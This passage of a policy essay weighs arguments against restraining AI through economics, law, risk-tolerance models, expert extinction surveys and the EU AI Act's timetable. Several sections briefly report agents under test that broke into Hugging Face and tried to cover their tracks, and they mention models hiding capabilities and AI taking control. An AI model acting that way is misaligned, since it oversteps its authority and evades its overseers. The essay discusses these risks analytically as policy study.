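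Early figures are consistent with this view. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that economic growth was still average and American unemployment was still below 5%.

If harm mostly comes from how people use AI, it makes sense to defend the places where the harm would occur, an approach Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience. Suppose a criminal asks a model for a friendly email to an accountant. The model can't distinguish this from a request for a marketing email, but the accountant's mail filter can check the sender and any links. Similarly, a laboratory supplier can screen orders for dangerous DNA whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook.

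Some opponents of restraint argue against nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful models in a few hands through licences, chip export controls or bans on open-weight models. They expect it to fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. It could also make flaws more damaging, because if thousands of services run on one approved model, a single flaw affects them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

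They are equally doubtful that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might run through red lights, but its owner would shut it down long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory. They call the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues a goal its makers did not intend, speculative because further research could show that the true risk is zero.

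Narayanan and Kapoor still support some regulation, including transparency rules, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and they call regulation versus innovation a false tradeoff. A review on the legal website Jotwell says their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and job losses.

One objection is that criminals don't have to wait for organisations to change. A hacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while the hospital he attacks may need a year to replace its software. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in their May 2026 essay and say that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They would give defenders better tools and pay people to find weaknesses. But they admit that governments have done little of this, so a legislature that rejects nonproliferation could easily fail to build resilience too.

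The OpenAI incident exposed a second weakness in the theory, which places most of the danger after deployment, when a system has already earned some trust. These agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised their position in September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

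Kapoor and Narayanan still think the main claim holds. They argue that the agents were bad at covering their tracks, and that the public reacted strongly while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. That fairly describes July, but a more capable agent might hide better. Kapoor and Narayanan now want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how the companies are run, partly to slow frontier AI development. They have moved closer to Amodei's position, though they put more faith in containing agents than in giving them the right goals.

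Recursive self-improvement could be a more serious problem for the theory. A footnote in the September 2025 guide says the theory is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some such break with the past. He doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, because a model that improved itself would not thereby change how hospitals or courts work. But this answers worries about jobs better than it answers the worry that a system could take control without first being widely adopted. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that AI's impact may be gradual at first and still not resemble that of past technologies.

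Much of this disagreement is about evidence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 after critics complained that nobody had observed the harms it was meant to prevent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring evidence of harm before regulating can delay the rules that would produce that evidence. For example, a company that doesn't have to report accidents can truthfully say that none are on record. This argument supports mandatory reporting much more clearly than it supports a ban.

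### Existing law already reaches most harms

Fraud is illegal whether the criminal writes the email himself or has a chatbot do it. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, therefore favours what he calls "permissionless innovation". According to *Radical Optionality*, this would limit governments to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards.

Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) recommends identifying where a risk arises before choosing a remedy. In 2024, for instance, criminals used deepfakes of colleagues on a video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into transferring about $25 million. A company rule requiring telephone confirmation of large transfers would address that risk more directly than a limit on training video models.

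Existing law has worked in several cases. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 over its claims about the "robot lawyer" it advertised. Anthropic's settlement with authors resolved claims under copyright law that long predates chatbots.

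President Trump took the same approach to crime in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026. Section 4 requires the attorney general to prioritize enforcing existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers.

But those laws are a poor fit for an agent that breaks in by itself. American computer-crime law generally punishes intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. Victims could still sue for negligence, but they would have to show what a careful company would have done, and the industry has no settled standard. That is partly why Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to clarify liability. Legislators have also had to fill other gaps. In 2025 Congress made it a federal crime to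 publish intimate deepfakes without consent, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a product liability directive that explicitly covers software.

Very large harms are even harder to deal with afterwards, because the company responsible may be unable to pay for the damage, or nobody may survive to sue it. Kolt (2024) argues that AI companies underinvest in safety because they are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harms they cause. Suppose a company worth $50 billion plans a training run with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. A $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be worth buying for society as a whole, but the company would lose money by buying it.

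Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap without requiring a licence, though no insurer could cover extinction. Another option is to regulate at several points, since checks at one point don't make checks at another unnecessary. Lawfare notes that aviation has rules for designing, maintaining and flying aircraft, and recommends that AI rules likewise cover development, deployment and use.

Some opponents say new rules would be worse than the gaps they are meant to fill. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense, and that no government would consider rules against misaligned AI. The first claim is a good reason to watch who writes the rules, but the second is out of date, since a bill to ban superintelligence is now before Congress.

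### Restraint at home hands the lead to rivals

If the United States stops developing generative AI and China doesn't, the world may get the same technology slightly later from a government that Americans trust less. Vice President J. D. Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund, stresses economic competition. In a 2024 ITIF report, Hodan Omaar argued that China was advancing fast enough to catch up with the United States and perhaps overtake it.

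There is also a military argument against restraint. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the comparison with electricity but still opposes slowing down, because adversaries would keep improving their means of attack while America's defences did not improve. People can therefore oppose restraint because they think AI is extremely dangerous.

In Executive Order 14409, Trump attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their hacking ability.

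Officials and industry figures fought over these terms. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he changed his mind after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the draft had allowed 90 days for the review. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks secured the shorter period, and that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for the clause on licensing.

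That clause provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Congress could still create a licence, and an executive order couldn't stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or the review was too short to find the risks.

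In June the administration was worried enough about Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models to apply export controls, which forced the company to remove them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing". If that is right, American companies face licensing delays with no published criteria for getting a licence.

Another problem with the rivalry argument is that China restrains its own companies. Since August 2023, it has required providers of many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch. These rules mostly concern political content, and companies such as DeepSeek have still come close to the frontier, so requiring approval before release evidently doesn't prevent companies from competing.

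The length of the delay matters more. If the American lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues' estimate suggests, Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait could use up a third to a half of it each time. That is a serious loss, but it would leave some lead. A pause of several years would leave none unless other countries joined in, which would raise the question of how to verify that they kept their promise.

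Inventing a technology first may also matter less than using it well. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Jeffrey Ding's research, which shows that a country's power and growth depend heavily on how widely it spreads an innovation through its economy. A ban on everyday AI products could therefore do more economic damage than a limit on the largest training runs. This argument will not reassure people who expect superintelligence, because the first country to build it might gain a decisive advantage. But that country would also be harmed if nobody could control the system.

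### Which restraints the arguments oppose, and who gains

The five arguments oppose different measures. The table gives a rough judgement of how strongly each one counts against four kinds of restraint.

| Argument | Safety reports and audits | Licence before release | Ban on scraped-data chatbots | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost benefits | Hardly | Depends on the delay | Strongly | Only if the forecasts are right |
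| Free expression | Weakly, though forced disclosure can raise speech issues | Strongly | Strongly | Weakly |
| Normal technology | Not at all | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly, unless AI starts to improve itself |
| Existing law is enough | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly | Weakly, as lawsuits come too late |
| Rivals | Hardly | Depends on the delay | Strongly | Strongly, unless rivals agree to one too |

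Only Thierer's version of the argument from existing law is a reason to reject nearly every new restraint. A person could accept the other four arguments and still support compulsory audits.

Both sides have money at stake. Andreessen and Sacks invest in technology companies, and OpenAI and Insilico sell the products they helped test. On the other side, authors' societies could collect licence fees if scraping became illegal, and Adobe's Firefly could win customers from banned competitors. Anthropic markets itself as the careful laboratory, so strict rules could cost it less than they would a less cautious competitor.

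Elon Musk has both supported and opposed restraints on AI. He signed the 2023 pause letter the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, which did not yet have a model. In 2026 xAI sued to overturn a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, and the law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department intervened in the case.

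## How much risk the benefits would justify

Many people believe that AI could cure diseases and that it could also kill everyone, so they have to decide how large a chance of extinction they would accept for the cures. The benefits measured so far, such as fewer diagnostic errors in Nairobi clinics, are far too small to justify a serious risk of extinction. The decision is harder for the much larger benefits that people expect from future models.

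### Precaution and its costs

The precautionary principle is the view that serious possible harm justifies restraint before anyone has proved the harm. Governments adopted a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which says that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to introduce a technology to prove that it is safe. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* says the signatories of the 2023 pause letter were following the principle. The letter's demand for systems that are safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" comes close to a strong version.

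The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle would forbid restraint as well as action. Keeping a drug off the market may kill patients it would have cured, and closing nuclear plants may lead to more burning of coal. If possible harm is enough to rule out an action, a government can neither approve the drug nor reject it. The same reasoning would rule out a ban on advanced AI if the ban delayed cures.

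Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes, especially irreversible ones whose probability nobody can estimate. In such cases, he argues, society should pay for a margin of safety, much as a homeowner buys insurance, and take the price into account. A stricter rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only if nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes are unacceptable, and people care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and its probability is at best disputed. But people differ in how much they care about the gains. A well-paid 30-year-old may not mind missing the chance to become richer, while a cancer patient may care about little except a cure.

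### A tenfold gain against a chance of extinction

Suppose a government has to make a single, irrevocable choice about a new AI system. If it allows the system, there is a probability p that everyone dies at once, and otherwise everyone's consumption becomes ten times higher forever. If it refuses, life goes on as before. No government faces such a simple choice, but the example isolates what determines how much risk the benefits would justify.

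Set present consumption at 1 and the value of being dead at 0, and value a year of life at six years' consumption. A year of life now scores 6, and a year of life after success scores 6 plus the gain from the extra consumption. The government should accept if

(1 − p)(6 + gain) ≥ 6

The highest acceptable p is therefore the gain divided by (6 + gain).

The gain depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion. When that number is 1 (logarithmic utility), an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone who consumes ten times more. At 2 it is worth a hundredth as much, and at 3 a thousandth.

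| Relative risk aversion | Gain from tenfold consumption | Highest acceptable risk | Highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 2.30 | 28% | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 2 | 0.9 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.495 | 8% | 8% |

With logarithmic utility, every tenfold increase in wealth adds 2.30 to utility, so enough wealth can compensate for almost any risk. With risk aversion of 2, the gain can never exceed 1, and a tenfold increase already provides nine-tenths of that, while extinction always means losing the full 6. Someone who expects AI to make people a thousand times richer therefore has hardly any more reason to accept the risk than someone who expects it to make them ten times richer.

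The acceptable risk also depends on how much people already consume. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the average could accept a risk of up to 26% for the same tenfold increase, but someone who consumes twice the average could accept only 6%.

### Jones's estimates and the value of longer lives

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, developed this reasoning in more detail in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He takes the factor of six from the United States, where people typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

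In Jones's simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, compared with a historical American rate of about 2%, and has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to further growth, so at some point they should switch the AI off. With logarithmic utility, they should run it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both yearly risks to show how sensitive the answer is to them.

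His richer model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start and calculates the highest risk worth taking. It assumes that without AI, consumption would keep growing by 2% a year and people would live to 100 on average. In some versions, AI also doubles life expectancy to 200.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespan |
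|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With risk aversion of 2 or 3, these limits on the risk that wealth alone would justify are lower than in the tenfold example, because ordinary growth would eventually make people much richer anyway. Infinite consumption would justify a 14% risk if the economy otherwise didn't grow, but only about half that if it grew by 2% a year.

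Longer lives change the result far more than money does. An extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does as people get richer, and it offsets the years that extinction would take away. A rich country's case for a large gamble therefore depends mostly on medicine. But assuming that AI would halve the death rate goes far beyond anything it has achieved in a clinical trial. The gamble also makes much less sense if narrower systems, such as those that design drugs, could deliver the same medicine without superintelligence.

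Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the limit. With infinite consumption, risk aversion of 2 and no change in lifespan, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more that people value. With doubled lifespans, it rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. Part of that increase comes from assuming that the population would grow faster forever. With a fixed number of births, Jones gets a limit of 50%.

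He also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) adds that option to the model. Houlden later found a mistake in the code, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice in some cases.

### Learning about harm before adopting

Waiting is more attractive if society can use the time to learn how dangerous a technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) studied how fast different parts of an economy should adopt a technology that makes them more productive but might cause a disaster through misuse. They concluded that adoption should start slowly and speed up as society learns more about the risks.

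Suppose a country could adopt an AI system throughout its economy and gain $10 billion a year for ten years. The system has a 20% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would instead cost the country $300 billion, and nobody could undo the adoption. Adopting immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × $100 billion − 0.2 × $300 billion, or $20 billion. If a year of small trials would reveal the flaw, the country could give up one year of benefits to avoid the possible loss. Waiting would then have an expected value of 0.8 × $90 billion, or $72 billion, less the cost of the trials.

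The example depends on adoption being hard to reverse. If the country could easily remove a faulty system, it could adopt at once and correct mistakes later. The example also assumes that small trials reveal the flaw. A cautious year may reveal nothing if a danger appears only when millions of people use a system, or if a model hides what it can do.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) states in the abstract of its published version that faster growth makes slower adoption optimal if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. This is a reason to doubt the usual argument against restraint, which is that more is lost by delaying when progress is faster. A company would adopt the technology too quickly if other people bore part of the damage. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best policy in the paper's model could combine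 a tax on machine learning with limits on its use in particular sectors.

That argument supports gradual deployment, and it supports use bans or licensing in risky sectors much better than it supports a ban on all generative AI. It applies less well to extinction, because society can learn from a disaster in one industry and keep the technology out of others, but it could not learn from extinction. The economist Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance, but that remedy would also be impossible after extinction.

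### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped popularise the worry about superintelligence with a 2014 book, but he now warns that many people could also die while waiting for it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease soon will.

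He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would raise average life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk p below about 97%.

The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as one lived next year. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the medium rate in Bostrom's later models, the break-even risk falls to about 44%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the break-even risk would be 33% even without discounting. Both are still large risks.

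Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. If people have 40 years left on average, roughly one in 40 dies each year. Suppose the risk today is 20%. If a year's work would reduce it to 15%, the average person gains by waiting. If it would reduce the risk only to 19%, more people would die during the wait than the extra safety would be expected to save. In most of his cases the best delay is no more than a few years, though he would never launch a system that was almost certain to kill everyone and that research could not make safer.

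He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so the best plan is often to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. This is a reason to require a licence before release rather than pause training immediately. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before they were released, so delaying release protects the public only if the developer can contain the system in the meantime.

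Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and make people less willing to accept another one later, or it could drive the work to less careful developers. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in capability when it ended. He says his models do not by themselves imply any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he wouldn't endorse looking only at existing people's interests, all things considered.

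The models suggest that older people should want superintelligence sooner, since they have less time to wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, disagrees. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls speeding up AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. He might accept Bostrom's arithmetic and still think that the risk is too high, that safety work needs longer, or that his own lifespan isn't the only thing that matters.

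### What experts estimate

A government can't use any of these models to decide what to do without an estimate of the actual risk. The research group AI Impacts conducted the latest large survey of researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them.

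The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% for the 2023 survey. The spread matters more than the average. As Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the answers in the newer survey were at or below 1%, and another quarter were between 25% and 100%.

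Other well-known estimates concern different outcomes and periods.

| Who | Outcome | Period and conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No time limit | Median 10% |
| 272 experts in an MIT study, 2026 | More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years, without more safeguards | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
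| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | No period given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer, 2023 | "Doom" | No period given | Under 1% |

The Irving and Williams figures come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and LeCun's is in the references of *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was giving a personal view and considers the risk from today's models low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

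NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the MIT result, which people could easily mistake for an estimate of extinction risk. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage, so a single very costly cyberattack could meet the MIT definition. Nearly all the participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years, according to the demographic data in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They know the subject well, but people who already worry about a danger are more likely to choose a career studying it.

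Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a similar question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. AI Impacts invited researchers rather than polling an event's audience, but nine in ten of them did not take part. Staff at frontier companies, who publish less than they used to, were probably under-represented as well.

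### Why critics reject the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that the published probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but in their view, AI forecasters have neither a record of comparable events nor an accepted theory from which to calculate the risk of extinction.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that nobody can test the predictions. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. If humanity is still here in ten years, that won't settle whether Hubinger's estimate was right. Any estimate of the chance of nuclear war this decade has the same problem, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

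Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University doubts one of the main routes to extinction, an AI-designed virus. He compares making one to building with Lego without instructions, since one misplaced piece can ruin the result. His objection is useful because experiments could show whether AI makes building a virus easier. It doesn't address other routes, such as an AI system gradually taking over the economy and the armed forces.

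The survey answers seem to depend heavily on wording. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. Their answers to these similar questions differ by 56 years, so they may not have a settled view of an even less familiar event.

Chatbots' estimates cannot settle the matter either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the survey question and warns that their answers probably reflect the expert polls in their training data.

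A government may need a different number from the one a sincere, well-informed researcher gives. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will ever build superintelligence and a 20% chance that it would kill everyone if they did. The researcher would put the overall risk at 10%, but a government deciding whether to allow superintelligence should use 20%. A commenter on Hanania's article adds that some optimistic forecasters may already be assuming that governments will step in. If so, citing their low estimates as a reason not to step in would be circular.

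If we ignore those problems and compare the survey answers with Jones's limits, the researchers disagree about whether the gamble is worth taking. With risk aversion of 2, 10% growth and no change in lifespan, the limit is 4.9%, so at least half would consider the gamble too dangerous. If AI also doubled lifespans, the limit would be 29%, and about three-quarters would accept the gamble. Better surveys would not resolve this disagreement, because it also depends on what benefits AI would bring and how much people value those benefits.

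### Future generations, unequal shares and consent

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Bostrom deliberately leaves these future lives out of his 2026 paper. He included them in a 2003 paper and found that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. A future lasting millions of years would lose little by starting a century late. This reasoning supports a moratorium that ends once the technology is safe more than it supports a permanent ban, which could deprive all later generations of the benefits.

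A person can care about whether humanity continues even if they accept some philosophers' reply that nobody is wronged by never being born. Many parents would refuse a gamble that offered them centuries of extra life at a one-in-four risk to their children. Jones notes that his models also leave out many people's intuition that a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is worse than a certainty that a tenth of the population will die. The models treat the two as equal because each person's own risk is the same.

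The models also average over winners and losers. A poor person has more to gain from a tenfold increase in consumption, and can rationally accept more risk to get it, but only if their own consumption rises. Average consumption could rise tenfold while a farmer in Malawi gained nothing. The highest extinction risk he could rationally accept would then be zero, but he would face the same risk as an investor in OpenAI.

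Nobody has asked the farmer for his consent either. Bostrom's heart patient chooses the operation for himself, whereas a company that builds superintelligence imposes the risk on eight billion people. Bostrom could reply that a ban also imposes a risk without consent, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might have saved some of them. Killing people is morally different from failing to save them, but the difference matters less for a government that would use the law to stop others from trying to save them. Governments also impose risks without asking each person, for example by allowing cars and power stations, but voters can change those rules after an accident, which they could not do after extinction.

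## Whether law can keep pace with the industry

Once a government has decided how much risk to accept, it still has to write that decision into law, and the technology may change before the law takes effect. Scholars call this the pacing problem. In 2011 the American legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues argued that it was getting worse because technology was speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some new products fall under outdated rules and others under none.

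David Collingridge, a British scholar, described a related dilemma in 1980. A government can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 2005, for example, a government could easily have set rules for the design of social media, but few people knew which rules to ask for.

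Faster legislation would ease the pacing problem but wouldn't resolve Collingridge's dilemma. A parliament that legislated as soon as a technology appeared would have to guess which harms to prevent.

### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI by its use, so software that ranked job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would not. The EU's digital policy chief, Margrethe Vestager, called the draft "future-proof", according to Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms*. Reuters' *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023) notes that the 108-page proposal used the word "chatbot" once.

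ChatGPT came out while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, which was designed to regulate AI by use. That approach was a poor fit for a model that could rank applicants, filter spam and do thousands of other jobs. In February 2023 Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, said that the Act would not cover generative AI in depth. By the end of April, he and a few colleagues had drafted rules for it, a task that took them 11 days. The final text gives every developer of a general-purpose model some duties, such as summarising the model's training data, and imposes stricter duties on developers of the most capable models.

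| Date | Event | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the text | 31 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Its first use bans apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
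| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | 87 |

The EU postponed the last two dates in July 2026, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Many national authorities were late too.

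Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, disputes critics' claim that ChatGPT proved regulators are always one product behind. The Future of Life Institute, where he leads European policy, warned about the missing rules in August 2021, and EU governments were discussing them by that November. Uuk helped shape the rules he is defending, but the dates support him. At least some people had foreseen the problem before ChatGPT added political pressure to fix it.

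The EU's slowness in passing its AI Act even helped. The Berkman Klein Center (2023), a research centre at Harvard, points out that the European Parliament was still deliberating when ChatGPT appeared, so it could add new provisions. If the EU had passed the draft within a year, the new law would not have covered general-purpose models.

The delay in enforcement is harder to defend. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and by then their developers will probably have replaced most of them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) notes that the Commission gained the power to fine developers only days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. In November it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there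 had been and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Some of this slowness comes from a lack of staff. The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Hiring more evaluators would help without any change to the law.

### How much AI improves while legislators negotiate

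METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. In 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The more recent doubling time is closer to four months.

The EU AI Act entered into force 39 months after it was proposed. Suppose the best AI model could manage a one-minute task at the start of that period. If the length of task that the best model can manage doubled every seven months, it would grow about 48-fold, to 48 minutes, by the end. If it doubled every four months, it would grow about 860-fold, to 14 hours. Over the 63 months between the proposal and the date when the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models, it would grow about 500-fold at the slower rate and 55,000-fold at the faster one.

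The seven-month figure better describes the period when the EU was negotiating the AI Act, but the four-month figure is probably the better guide for bills now before legislatures. If the Sanders-Casar bill, introduced in September 2026, took as long as the AI Act, it would come into force in December 2029.

But these factors exaggerate how quickly a law goes out of date. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that are easy to check, unlike much of the work people do, and a hospital couldn't rely on a system that failed half the time. Completing tasks 48 times as long also doesn't make a model 48 times as dangerous. Some rules hardly age. A ban on social scoring, for example, covers a clever scoring system as well as a crude one. The measure does capture how much an agent can do before a person has to step in, which matters a lot for incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

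### How a compute threshold ages

A rule that depends on a number can become outdated much faster. The AI Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If that amount falls threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations now will need 10²⁵ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, in two years. If it falls sixfold a year, the model will need 10²⁵ ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10²³. In either case, the later model would be far below the threshold but as capable as one that reaches it today.

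| Yearly fall in compute needed | Now | In one year | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Sixfold | 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| Sixtyfold | 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The threefold rate is close to the best-known estimate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, cites research finding that the compute language models need to reach a given performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests on a single scale and found somewhat faster progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says progress could speed up further if AI takes over the research.

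A developer can also stay below a threshold without waiting for better algorithms. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways that Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos had identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute for inference. The last adds nothing to the training total, and *Beyond Training* found no existing threshold regime that imposes duties on inference.

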